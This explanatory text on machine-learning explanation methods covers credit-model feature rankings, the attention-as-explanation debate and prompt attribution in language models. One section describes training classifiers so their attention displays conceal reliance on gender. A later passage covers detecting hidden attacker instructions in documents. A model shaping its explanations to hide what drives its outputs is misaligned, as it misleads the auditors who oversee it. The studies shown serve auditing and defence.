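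Their most worrying result comes from a simulation of 10,000 credit applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given for refusal depended on which of 25 models the lender used. This result is more relevant to lenders than the survey, because it concerns the reasons given to individual applicants. However, the most common change was between salary and bonus, and a lender could avoid such changes by reporting all five kinds as "insufficient income".

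### Averaging over 25 models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models with different seeds, averaging each feature's importance and reporting a tie when the models don't clearly separate two features. To decide this, they calculate

Z = |average difference| / (s / √M),

where M is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two features' scores. A value below 1.96 counts as a tie. For example, if income scores 0.02 higher than the debt ratio on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across 25 models, Z is 0.02/(0.1/5) = 1, and the report should list them as tied.

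In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%. It helped much less with the most unstable pair of features in the breast cancer data, two measurements of size, where the rate fell from 45% to 30%. The rate reached zero with 50 models, but probably only because the researchers had trained just 50, so every average used the same ones. By their own formula, this pair needs about 120 models.

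### Testing one deployed model

A tester may have only one model to approve, and that model's ranking of features doesn't change unless someone retrains it. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and say the instability arises when people retrain, audit or compare models. Whether the instability matters to the tester depends on what the explanation is supposed to support.

The scores of other models are not evidence of why this model refused this applicant. The first model in the table above uses only income. Averaged over many retrained models, income and the debt ratio might tie in importance, and Caraker and colleagues suggest that a refusal notice could then name both jointly. That notice would be wrong for this model, because changing the debt ratio alone never changes the output. It would also be hard to reconcile with the rule that reasons must describe the factors actually considered.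 A tester can check which entries affect the output by changing one at a time. But to advise the applicant, the tester should change both together, since a higher income also lowers the debt ratio.

Retraining matters when a claim has to hold for more than one model. A lender might approve a training procedure once and then retrain every quarter. Its staff might take a new top feature to mean that lending policy had changed, or conclude from one ranking that income predicts default better than the debt ratio does. Testing such claims requires training several models and varying whatever will vary in practice. With random sampling of rows and columns switched off, the boosting software XGBoost gave the same ranking for all 50 seeds. When each model was trained on a different 80% of the training rows, 45 pairs of features in the breast cancer data were unstable.

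The same distinction applies to the result on fairness audits. Suppose postcode, which can stand in for race, is correlated with income and about equally important. Caraker and colleagues show that an audit of one model is then about equally likely to rank either feature first. This is a serious problem for a regulator who wants to approve a training procedure, because even if one model relies mostly on income, the next may not. But if two retrained models differ in how much they rely on postcode, audits that reach different conclusions about them can both be right. An auditor can also test directly whether the deployed model uses postcode at all, without ranking it against income.

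### When methods disagree about the same model

Explanations can conflict even when nobody retrains the model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 21 said they had often run into such conflicts. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the score.

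The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. If one method ranks income, debt ratio and age as the top three features, and another ranks debt ratio, income and savings, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0.

They compared LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and gradient times input, which multiplies each feature by its gradient. They drew enough samples for each method that random variation should explain little of the disagreement. The table gives some of the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings.

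| Data | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants, neural network | 10 of the 15 possible pairs | Negative for some defendants |
| News articles | LIME and the others | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News articles | SHAP and the others | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Photographs, by region | LIME and SHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the first pair disagreed strongly with the second. This is expected because the first pair measures the effect of small changes, while the second also depends on how far each feature is from a baseline. Two versions of SHAP can also conflict. Sarpong and Commey note that independent and conditional replacement agree only when the features are independent of one another.

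Checking whether two explanation methods agree therefore can't prove either one right or wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This might make reports less confusing, but it wouldn't show that the explanations are faithful to how the model decides.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in two thirds of the conflicts that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7%. They mostly chose a method because of its theory or publication date (33%), because its explanation matched their intuition better (32%), or because they believed LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and the other reasons have little to do with the particular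 model.

Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. These 12 people make up the paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do. The other two proposed measuring faithfulness.

### A benchmark with no overall winner

Measuring faithfulness doesn't settle the choice either. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared a new method with four established ones on artificial tabular data in which only five or six of the 20 features affected the label. The table shows what share of the features with the highest true scores each method found on two of the three artificial tasks. It also shows each method's rank on two real datasets under ROAR, the test that removes the top features and retrains the model.

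| Method | Linear task | Interaction task | Income data | Credit card data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG (new) | 0.895 | 0.521 | 5th | 3rd |
| LIME | 0.915 | 0.367 | 3rd | 1st |
| SHAP | 0.801 | 0.478 | 4th | 2nd |
| Integrated gradients | 0.685 | 0.463 | 1st | 4th |
| Gradient times input | 0.643 | 0.467 | 2nd | 5th |

LIME did best when the labels followed a linear rule and worst when they depended on products of features. The new method led on most measures for the artificial tasks but came last on the income data. On the real data, however, the best and worst methods differed by at most 0.01 on a score of about 0.4.

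The artificial tasks are also an imperfect test of faithfulness, because the true scores come from the formula that generated the labels, not from the network. On the harder tasks, the network fitted every training label, including the random errors, and it may have used irrelevant features to do so. If it did, a faithful explanation would give those features some weight and score lower as a result. Katakam's method filters out gradient patterns that are weak across the training data, so it could score well partly by hiding the network's reliance on irrelevant features.

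### Choosing the reasons for a refusal

A lender that has settled on a method still has choices to make when it prepares a refusal notice. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related features into factors, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference profile among those factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

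*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a case in which changing the comparison group changed the leading factor, although the applicant's record and the model stayed the same. The official interpretation of Regulation B allows comparisons with all applicants or with those at or just above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a comparison group close to the passing score, because a notice should help applicants see where they fell short.

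Shapley values can also hide a useful reason when they split a combined effect between features. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting the credit history or the credit use alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

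Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. If a model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither factor.

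## Attention weights in text classifiers

The conflicting explanations in the credit examples all came from methods applied to a finished model. A text classifier with an attention layer seems to avoid the need to choose a method, because it computes a weight for every word while making its prediction. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so developers can easily display them by shading the words. In 2019, several research groups tested whether such displays explain the predictions and reached conflicting conclusions.

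### How attention works

Most of the classifiers in these tests had three parts: an encoder that turned each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state, an attention layer that combined the hidden states into one list, and an output layer that turned that list into a score.

1. The layer derives two lists of numbers from each hidden state, a key and a value. (In the simplest versions, the hidden state serves as both.)
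2. It compares each key with another list, the query. In question answering, the query comes from the question. In many classifiers, it is a fixed list that the model learned in training.
3. The comparison gives each word a matching score. A common formula is s = q · k / √d, where q is the query, k is the key and d is the length of each list.
4. A function called softmax turns the matching scores into weights.
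5. The layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

In symbols, word i gets the weight

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

and the layer's output is Σ αᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the value for word i. If two words have matching scores of 2.2 and 0, the exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

Suppose the first word has an attention weight of 0.9 and the second has a weight of 0.1. At full weight, the first word's value would add 0.1 to the model's score and the second's would add 5, so their actual contributions are 0.09 and 0.5. The second word gets a tenth of the attention but supplies about 85% of the score. If its value lowered the score by 5 instead, its contribution would be −0.5 but its weight would still be 0.1, so you can't tell from the shading whether a word is evidence for or against a prediction.

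Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) proved in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* that, for a classifier with a single attention layer, the gradient and LIME's coefficients depend on both a word's attention weight and what the output layer does with the word's value. If the output layer cancels the value, even a large weight has no effect on the score. In one text given to their sentiment classifier, the attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word, but LIME and four gradient-based scores did not.

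The encoder causes another problem. Many of the classifiers in the 2019 tests used a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word in both directions and keeps a running summary. The hidden state at each word is the summary at that point, so it also carries information from other words. In "not good", the hidden state at "good" may already reflect the "not", so a large weight there doesn't show which of the two words mattered. The same problem occurs in networks with many attention layers, where every position contains information from other words after the first layer or two.

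### Very different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output. They tested this on LSTM classifiers for film reviews, news, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, and on models for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

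For each text, they compared the attention weights with two other scores for every word. One was the gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and the other was the leave-one-out score, the change in the output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and 0 means no relationship.

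The table gives average values of τ, with a range where the two classes differed. The last column is for a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

| Texts | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
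| Hospital summaries, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital summaries, type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Agreement was much better with the simple encoder, whose hidden states each carried information from only one word. This suggests that the LSTM's mixing of information across words caused much of the disagreement. The result also helps to answer Jain and Wallace's own objection that a long text has many unimportant words whose ranking is mostly noise, because the simple encoder processed the same unimportant words.

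Weak agreement between attention weights and the other scores doesn't show which is wrong, and Jain and Wallace did not treat the gradient or leave-one-out scores as the truth. The leave-one-out result is harder to dismiss because it measures how the model's output changes when a word is removed. But it can miss words that duplicate each other, since deleting one may change nothing.

The second experiment changed the attention weights but kept the hidden states fixed. In a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the original weights emphasised "waste". Different weights that emphasised "was" gave the same output, 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Randomly shuffling the original weights among the words typically changed the output by only 0.006.

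For each text, a search program looked for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The researchers measured the difference between the weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 0.69 in their units. Many texts came close to that maximum. The main exception was texts about patients whom the model classified as diabetic, where the prediction depended on a few indicative words and moving weight away from them changed the output.

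Suppose every hidden state would add 2 to the score at full weight. Then any set of weights adding up to 1 gives a score of 2. An LSTM can come close to this by spreading the influence of "waste" across the hidden states for the whole review. It would then be wrong to conclude that the model called the review negative because it put its weight on "waste", since the same hidden states would have given that answer with the weight almost anywhere.

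### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019) set a more modest standard in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those states represent. Their classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings in film, product and business reviews. In most of their tests, they set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

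Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision, even though these models typically divided attention among ten or fewer sentences. Some of this is harmless redundancy, since a model can lose one of several sentences about sport and still get a question's topic right.

They then removed items, highest-ranked first, until the decision changed, and compared attention with other rankings. One of these used the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. In the two-word example this gradient is 0.1 for the first word and 5 for the second, so it reverses the order given by the weights. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives the contributions, 0.09 and 0.5.

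Ranking by attention usually beat a random ranking, but ranking by gradient did better. In all 16 models whose encoders mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals to change the decision at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models with no such encoder, attention was about as good as the gradient or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's results with the simple encoder.

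The experiment can prove that a ranking is poor if removing a shorter list of items also changes the decision, since the longer list then contained unnecessary items, but it can't prove that a ranking is the best because nobody could try every combination. It also counts only changes in the top class, so it misses items that greatly lower the model's confidence without changing its answer. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

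### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, and no working model had produced them. For a film review of average length in the data, 179 words, the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't make the first one false.

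They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention by retraining each one with equal weights on all words and comparing F1 scores (1 is perfect). On the two news datasets, equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01, so those datasets could provide little evidence about attention either way. Jain and Wallace had found their weakest correlations on one of these datasets, the baseball and hockey posts.

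They also trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds. The weights hardly varied for sentences from film reviews. But the weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so very different weights for those patients are less surprising than they seemed. This variation doesn't show that the weights misdescribe any of the models, just as two credit models can rank income and debt differently and each ranking can be right about its own model.

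Their main experiment trained a whole new model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while using different weights. For each text, training minimised

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights),

where λ sets how strongly the training favours unusual weights. The table shows the most accurate adversaries among those whose weights differed from the original's by at least 0.4 on average, on the scale that ends at 0.69. The first three columns of numbers are F1 scores. "Prediction change" is the average difference in predicted probability.

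| Texts | Original | Equal weights | Adversary | Prediction change | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| Hospital summaries, diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Hospital summaries, anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |

So working models with very different attention weights and nearly identical predictions exist, as Jain and Wallace had suspected, but they are harder to produce than one would expect from the text-by-text search. When Wiegreffe and Pinter increased the difference in the diabetes weights to 0.646, the F1 score fell to 0.690.

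To test whether the weights contain useful information about words, they also trained a simple network that processes each word separately and forced it to use weights from another source.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
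| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights improved the simple network on every task, so they are not arbitrary. This is the best evidence in favour of attention, but it concerns only which words are useful for the task, because the test uses a different model from the one the tester wants to understand. Tests that retrain a network after deleting pixels have the same limitation.

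The adversary's results also support the critics. On full film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905, about the same as the original model's, but its attention weights guided the simple network less well than equal weights did. A tester therefore can't infer from a classifier's accuracy that its attention weights are informative.

### Common ground

The two sides agreed more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative weights exist for some tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone who expects attention to provide the one true, faithful account of a prediction. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that a model might be unlikely to produce the weights they had found, and that several explanations of one prediction may be reasonable. Both thought that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the model and the task. Lopardo and colleagues describe a 2022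 review of the debate that reached a similar view and noted that attention does well at revealing grammatical relationships. Dangal and Shakya (2026) have since examined the question in generative language models, in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*.

They still disagreed about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers want only a plausible account of a decision, in which case finding a second account doesn't count against the first. A tester looking for shortcuts needs a faithful account, one that reflects how the model actually decided. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) describes a model whose attention was plausible but not faithful. People judged its attention sensible in 93.3% of cases, but someone checking words from the highest attention weight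 down would have needed about 17 words on average to reach the most influential one, which is worse than checking them in random order.

### Hiding a classifier's reliance on gender

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can keep a model's reliance on chosen words while removing nearly all the attention from them. During training, they added the penalty

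−λ log(1 − a),

where a is the total weight on the forbidden words. The penalty is 2.3λ when those words have 90% of the weight and 0.01λ when they have 1%.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that words such as "she" and "Mr." became useful shortcuts. Another task was to identify a person's gender from a biography, using labels the researchers had set by the pronouns. In the third, they attached an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film review and treated all the words of the review as forbidden, so a model that ignored the forbidden words could do no better than chance.

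The classifiers were LSTMs and BERT, a Google language model with 12 attention layers. BERT is a transformer, a network built mainly from such layers. All figures are percentages, and "attention" is the average total weight on the forbidden words.

| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Normal accuracy | Normal attention | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
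| Occupation, LSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | 0.01 |
| Gender, LSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.001 |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | under 0.001 |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.9 | under 0.01 |

Only the LSTM on film reviews lost much accuracy. The gender results are the clearest. No model got above 73% without pronouns, so models that stayed at 99.9% or 100% must still have been using them.

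The models did this in the two ways the earlier examples suggest. The LSTM moved information about the pronouns into the hidden states of neighbouring words. When the researchers set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training, it still identified gender correctly over 99% of the time. A simpler model with no encoder could not move the information. During training, it instead made the pronouns' values much larger, so that a tiny weight multiplied by a huge value still affected the score. When the researchers set its pronoun weights to zero, its accuracy fell to about 50%.

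Three graduate students then judged 50 of the LSTM's occupation predictions with each kind of display. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention weights and 0% when they saw the deceptive ones, although the model relied on gender in both cases. They also rated how well the shaded words captured what drove the predictions, giving the ordinary display 3.00 out of 4 and the deceptive one 2.67. An adversary trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method also got 0% on the gender question but scored only 1.00 on this rating, because it put nearly all its weight on one uninformative word. Three judges are very few, though they agreed almost perfectly.

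As with the COMPAS classifier, a tester could have discovered the fault by changing the input, replacing "Ms." with "Mr." and "she" with "he" throughout the biographies to see whether the predictions changed. Honest developers have no reason to add the penalty, but the experiment that used it still matters for their models, because it shows that attention can give an important word a small weight.

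### Attention rollout

In a transformer, the weights in the last layer refer to positions that have already exchanged information many times. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace those weights back to the original words. Their method, attention rollout, first averages the weights over each layer's heads, the separate attention calculations that run side by side. It then allows for the fact that each layer adds its result to what was already at the position. If A is a layer's table of weights and I is the table that keeps every position unchanged, rollout uses

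Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

and multiplies these tables together across the layers.

Take "not good" and two layers, and follow the position of "good". In the first layer it gives "not" a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, which the formula changes to 0.4 and 0.6. The position of "not" ends up with 0.9 from itself and 0.1 from "good". In the second layer, the position of "good" gives 0.2 to "not" and 0.8 to itself, which become 0.1 and 0.9. The share that comes from the word "not" is therefore

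0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45,

compared with a raw weight of 0.2 in the last layer.

A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from each word to the final position. It is much slower on long texts.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular to agree with "key". They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of blanking out each word. They also tried DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews. The table gives average rank correlations.

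| Weights | Blanking out, verb task | Gradient, verb task | Gradient, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Raw, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Rollout did much better than the raw weights in the last layer, but only slightly better than those in the first. On film reviews, none of the methods agreed much with the gradient. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also objected that the tests compared rollout only with raw attention, not with other attribution methods.

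Rollout assumes that information moves in proportion to the weights, so the mistake in the 0.9 and 0.1 example recurs at every layer. It also ignores the output layer, so it gives the same scores for every class. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes it as lacking a theoretical justification. Newer methods add gradients to make the scores specific to a class. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers that restores conservation in each layer.

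### Weighting by the size of the values

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, corrected for the values instead. They multiplied each weight by the length (norm) of the list of numbers that the layer adds for that word:

‖αf(x)‖,

where f(x) is the value after the layer's final transformation. This explained a puzzle about BERT. Earlier research had found that the model gives very large weights to the marker that separates two passages, yet changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's values are small where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so it contributes little. BERT also reduces the influence of very common words through their values, while the weights show almost no relationship with how common a word is.

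Attention in a German-to-English translation system can be compared with people's judgments of which words correspond. With raw weights, the best layer had an alignment error rate of 29.8%. Norm-weighted attention reduced it to 25.0%, compared with 28.4% and 21.0% for two programs designed for word alignment. Averaged over all layers, the error rate was still 60.4% with norm weighting, down from 68.5% with raw weights. The system didn't necessarily use the word pairs that people marked.

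The length of a value shows how much a layer adds, but not whether later layers use it. For example, the value (3, 4) has length 5, but an output layer that computes 4 times the first number minus 3 times the second gets 12 − 12 = 0, so the word has no effect on the score. For a classifier with one layer, the product that Lopardo and colleagues identified avoids this error because it includes the output layer, but they did not extend the proof to deeper networks.

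Some researchers questioned the need to make attention faithful when saliency methods already measure how inputs affect the output. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a 2020 paper that raised this objection. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) argues, however, that attention gives information about a model's internal workings that tests of its output may miss.

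Developers still use attention as an explanation, and they sometimes test it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and displays its attention weight for each sentence. The researchers removed the sentences with the highest weights and checked how the predictions changed. Removing the same number of randomly chosen sentences would show whether the highest-weighted ones matter more than others.

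## Attention and prompt attribution in generative language models

When a generative language model answers a question about a long contract, a tester may want to know which clauses produced the answer. A classifier makes one prediction for each text, but a generative model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the prompt and everything it has written so far, so an answer of 200 tokens involves 200 predictions. Researchers usually combine these by adding the logarithms of their probabilities, which gives the log-probability of the whole answer. A tester can also score a single sentence of the answer this way.

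Generative language models also have far more attention weights to interpret. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so every earlier position gets 144 attention weights for each new token. Llama 3.2 1B, from 2024, has 512 heads. Anyone displaying the weights has to average them or choose among them.

### Attention sinks

Much of this attention goes to the first token, whatever it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes models that sometimes give it 20% to 50% of their attention, even when it only marks the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

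Sinks arise because softmax weights must add up to 1. A head that attends to names must still distribute all its weight when a text contains no names. Suppose each of 100 words has a matching score of 0 and the start marker has a score of 4. The exponentials are 1 for each word and about 55 for the marker, so the marker gets 35% of the attention and each word gets less than 1%. If the marker's value is small, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for the separator in BERT, the head then adds very little.

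The first token suits this role because each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can therefore attend to the first token, and that the first token receives no information from other tokens.

Hiding the first token doesn't remove every sink from a display. *Surgery* (2026) defines a sink by the attention it receives, so a sink can occur at any position. It also shows that sinks are strong in some of a model's heads and weak in others. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found further sinks at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, although small base models had weak secondary sinks or none.

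Researchers disagree about whether sinks do anything. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites one account in which sinks let an attention head do nothing, and a newer one in which they carry information about the whole input. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the start marker can make a model much worse. A removal test might therefore also rate the marker as very important, which wouldn't help anyone find the clause that led to an answer.

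Attention sinks can also distort averages. Dangal and Shakya measured how much attention models pay to tokens at different distances. In Llama 3.2 1B, attention was 87% lower at a distance of 95 tokens than at 5, but at 100 it appeared to be 3.7 times as high as at 5. They left that distance out of their analysis because the token 100 positions back could be the first one in the text.

### Redirecting attention

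Dangal and Shakya also tested whether more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks would help. These function tokens may help a model carry context through a sentence. In every head, they added a constant to the tokens' matching scores before the softmax step. With the largest constant, 2, average attention to the tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama 3.2 1B. That rise is small, given that adding 2 multiplies a function token's weight by about 7.4 relative to an ordinary word's.

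| Model | Parameters | Random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | 1.6 points better at 10–30 tokens, 0.3 worse at 40–90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | Up to 5 points worse |

The gains and losses in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out, so no model had a clear net benefit. But these are small open models, and two seeds are too few to establish harm in the largest. The paper confirms the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, so sinks may have absorbed it at longer distances. It is also unclear what the points measure. The paper calls them changes in "degradation", but its formula for degradation describes how attention falls with distance, not how well the model predicts.

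In a second experiment, the models read facts about four invented names and had to pick out the right one. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above the other three in 84.0% of trials, and Llama 3.2 1B did so in 58.5%. Attention fell more steeply with distance in the Llama model, so the model whose attention fell less did better. That looks like what one would expect from the attention results, though Dangal and Shakya treat it as the opposite. Their view is better supported by the fact that both models improved as the distance grew, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

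They conclude that function tokens matter because of the information in their hidden states, not the attention they receive. The results are consistent with this explanation but too weak to establish it.

### Removing passages

A more direct test is to remove parts of the prompt and see what happens to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a way to trace a statement to the passages that caused it, which are not always passages that support it. If a model misreads a clause, nothing in the contract may support its answer, but the clause still caused the mistake and a tester needs to find it. The method works as follows:

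1. Split the supplied documents into sentences.
2. Delete each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. Record the probability p that the model would give its original answer after reading what is left.
4. Convert p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. Repeat this at least 32 times, then fit a linear model that predicts the log odds from which sentences were present. Its coefficients are the attributions.

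This is close to LIME, but has no kernel width to choose. The fit includes a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Random deletion also handles repeated information better than deleting one sentence at a time. Suppose two sentences give the same date and the model answers correctly if either is present. Deleting only one changes nothing, so both score 0. With random deletion, the model always answers correctly when the first sentence is present, but only half the time when it is absent, because the second sentence remains half the time. Each sentence is therefore credited with about half the effect.

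Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets by deleting the highest-scored sentences and measuring how far the answer's log-probability fell. With 32 rounds of deletion to learn from, ContextCite did at least as well as gradients, one-at-a-time deletion and attention averaged over all heads. The test favours ContextCite somewhat, because it learns from the same kind of deletion. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so good results for attention on one model don't justify trusting it on another.

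ContextCite was also tested on documents containing hidden instructions, which an attacker might add to control a model's answer. It ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time. But it also ranks some sentence first in every harmless document, so a tester would need a threshold and a false-alarm rate before using it to detect attacks.

### Learning which heads are informative

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used the results of deletions to find out which heads to rely on. Their method, AT2, gives each head h a coefficient θₕ and scores a passage by

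score = Σ θₕ × (attention from head h to the passage).

They fit the coefficients once for each model, so that the scores predict the effects of random deletions on 2,000 examples. With 32 deletions per example, this takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite needs to explain 2,000 answers. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as a single run.

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head attended to the three distances in the answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated text. Attention averaged over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token. Across the tests, AT2 did about as well as methods that need at least 32 deletions for every answer. This held for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions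 worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

These results are compatible with Dangal and Shakya's. AT2 uses attention to predict the effect of deleting a passage, while Dangal and Shakya changed attention in every head and looked for an improvement. Attention can predict the effect of a deletion even if changing attention brings no improvement. AT2's prediction could still fail for an unusual fault that affects the answer through heads with small coefficients, so a tester should confirm an important result by deleting the passage.

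### Following influence through the model's own text

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The answer may depend mostly on those steps, so a method that looks only for direct links between the prompt and the answer will miss the parts of the prompt that influenced it through the steps. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE to capture this indirect influence.

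CAGE uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, whether from the prompt or from the model. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 for each generated sentence. It then multiplies the scores along every path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the results. With the rescaled scores in a table A, the total influences are

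Y = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix.

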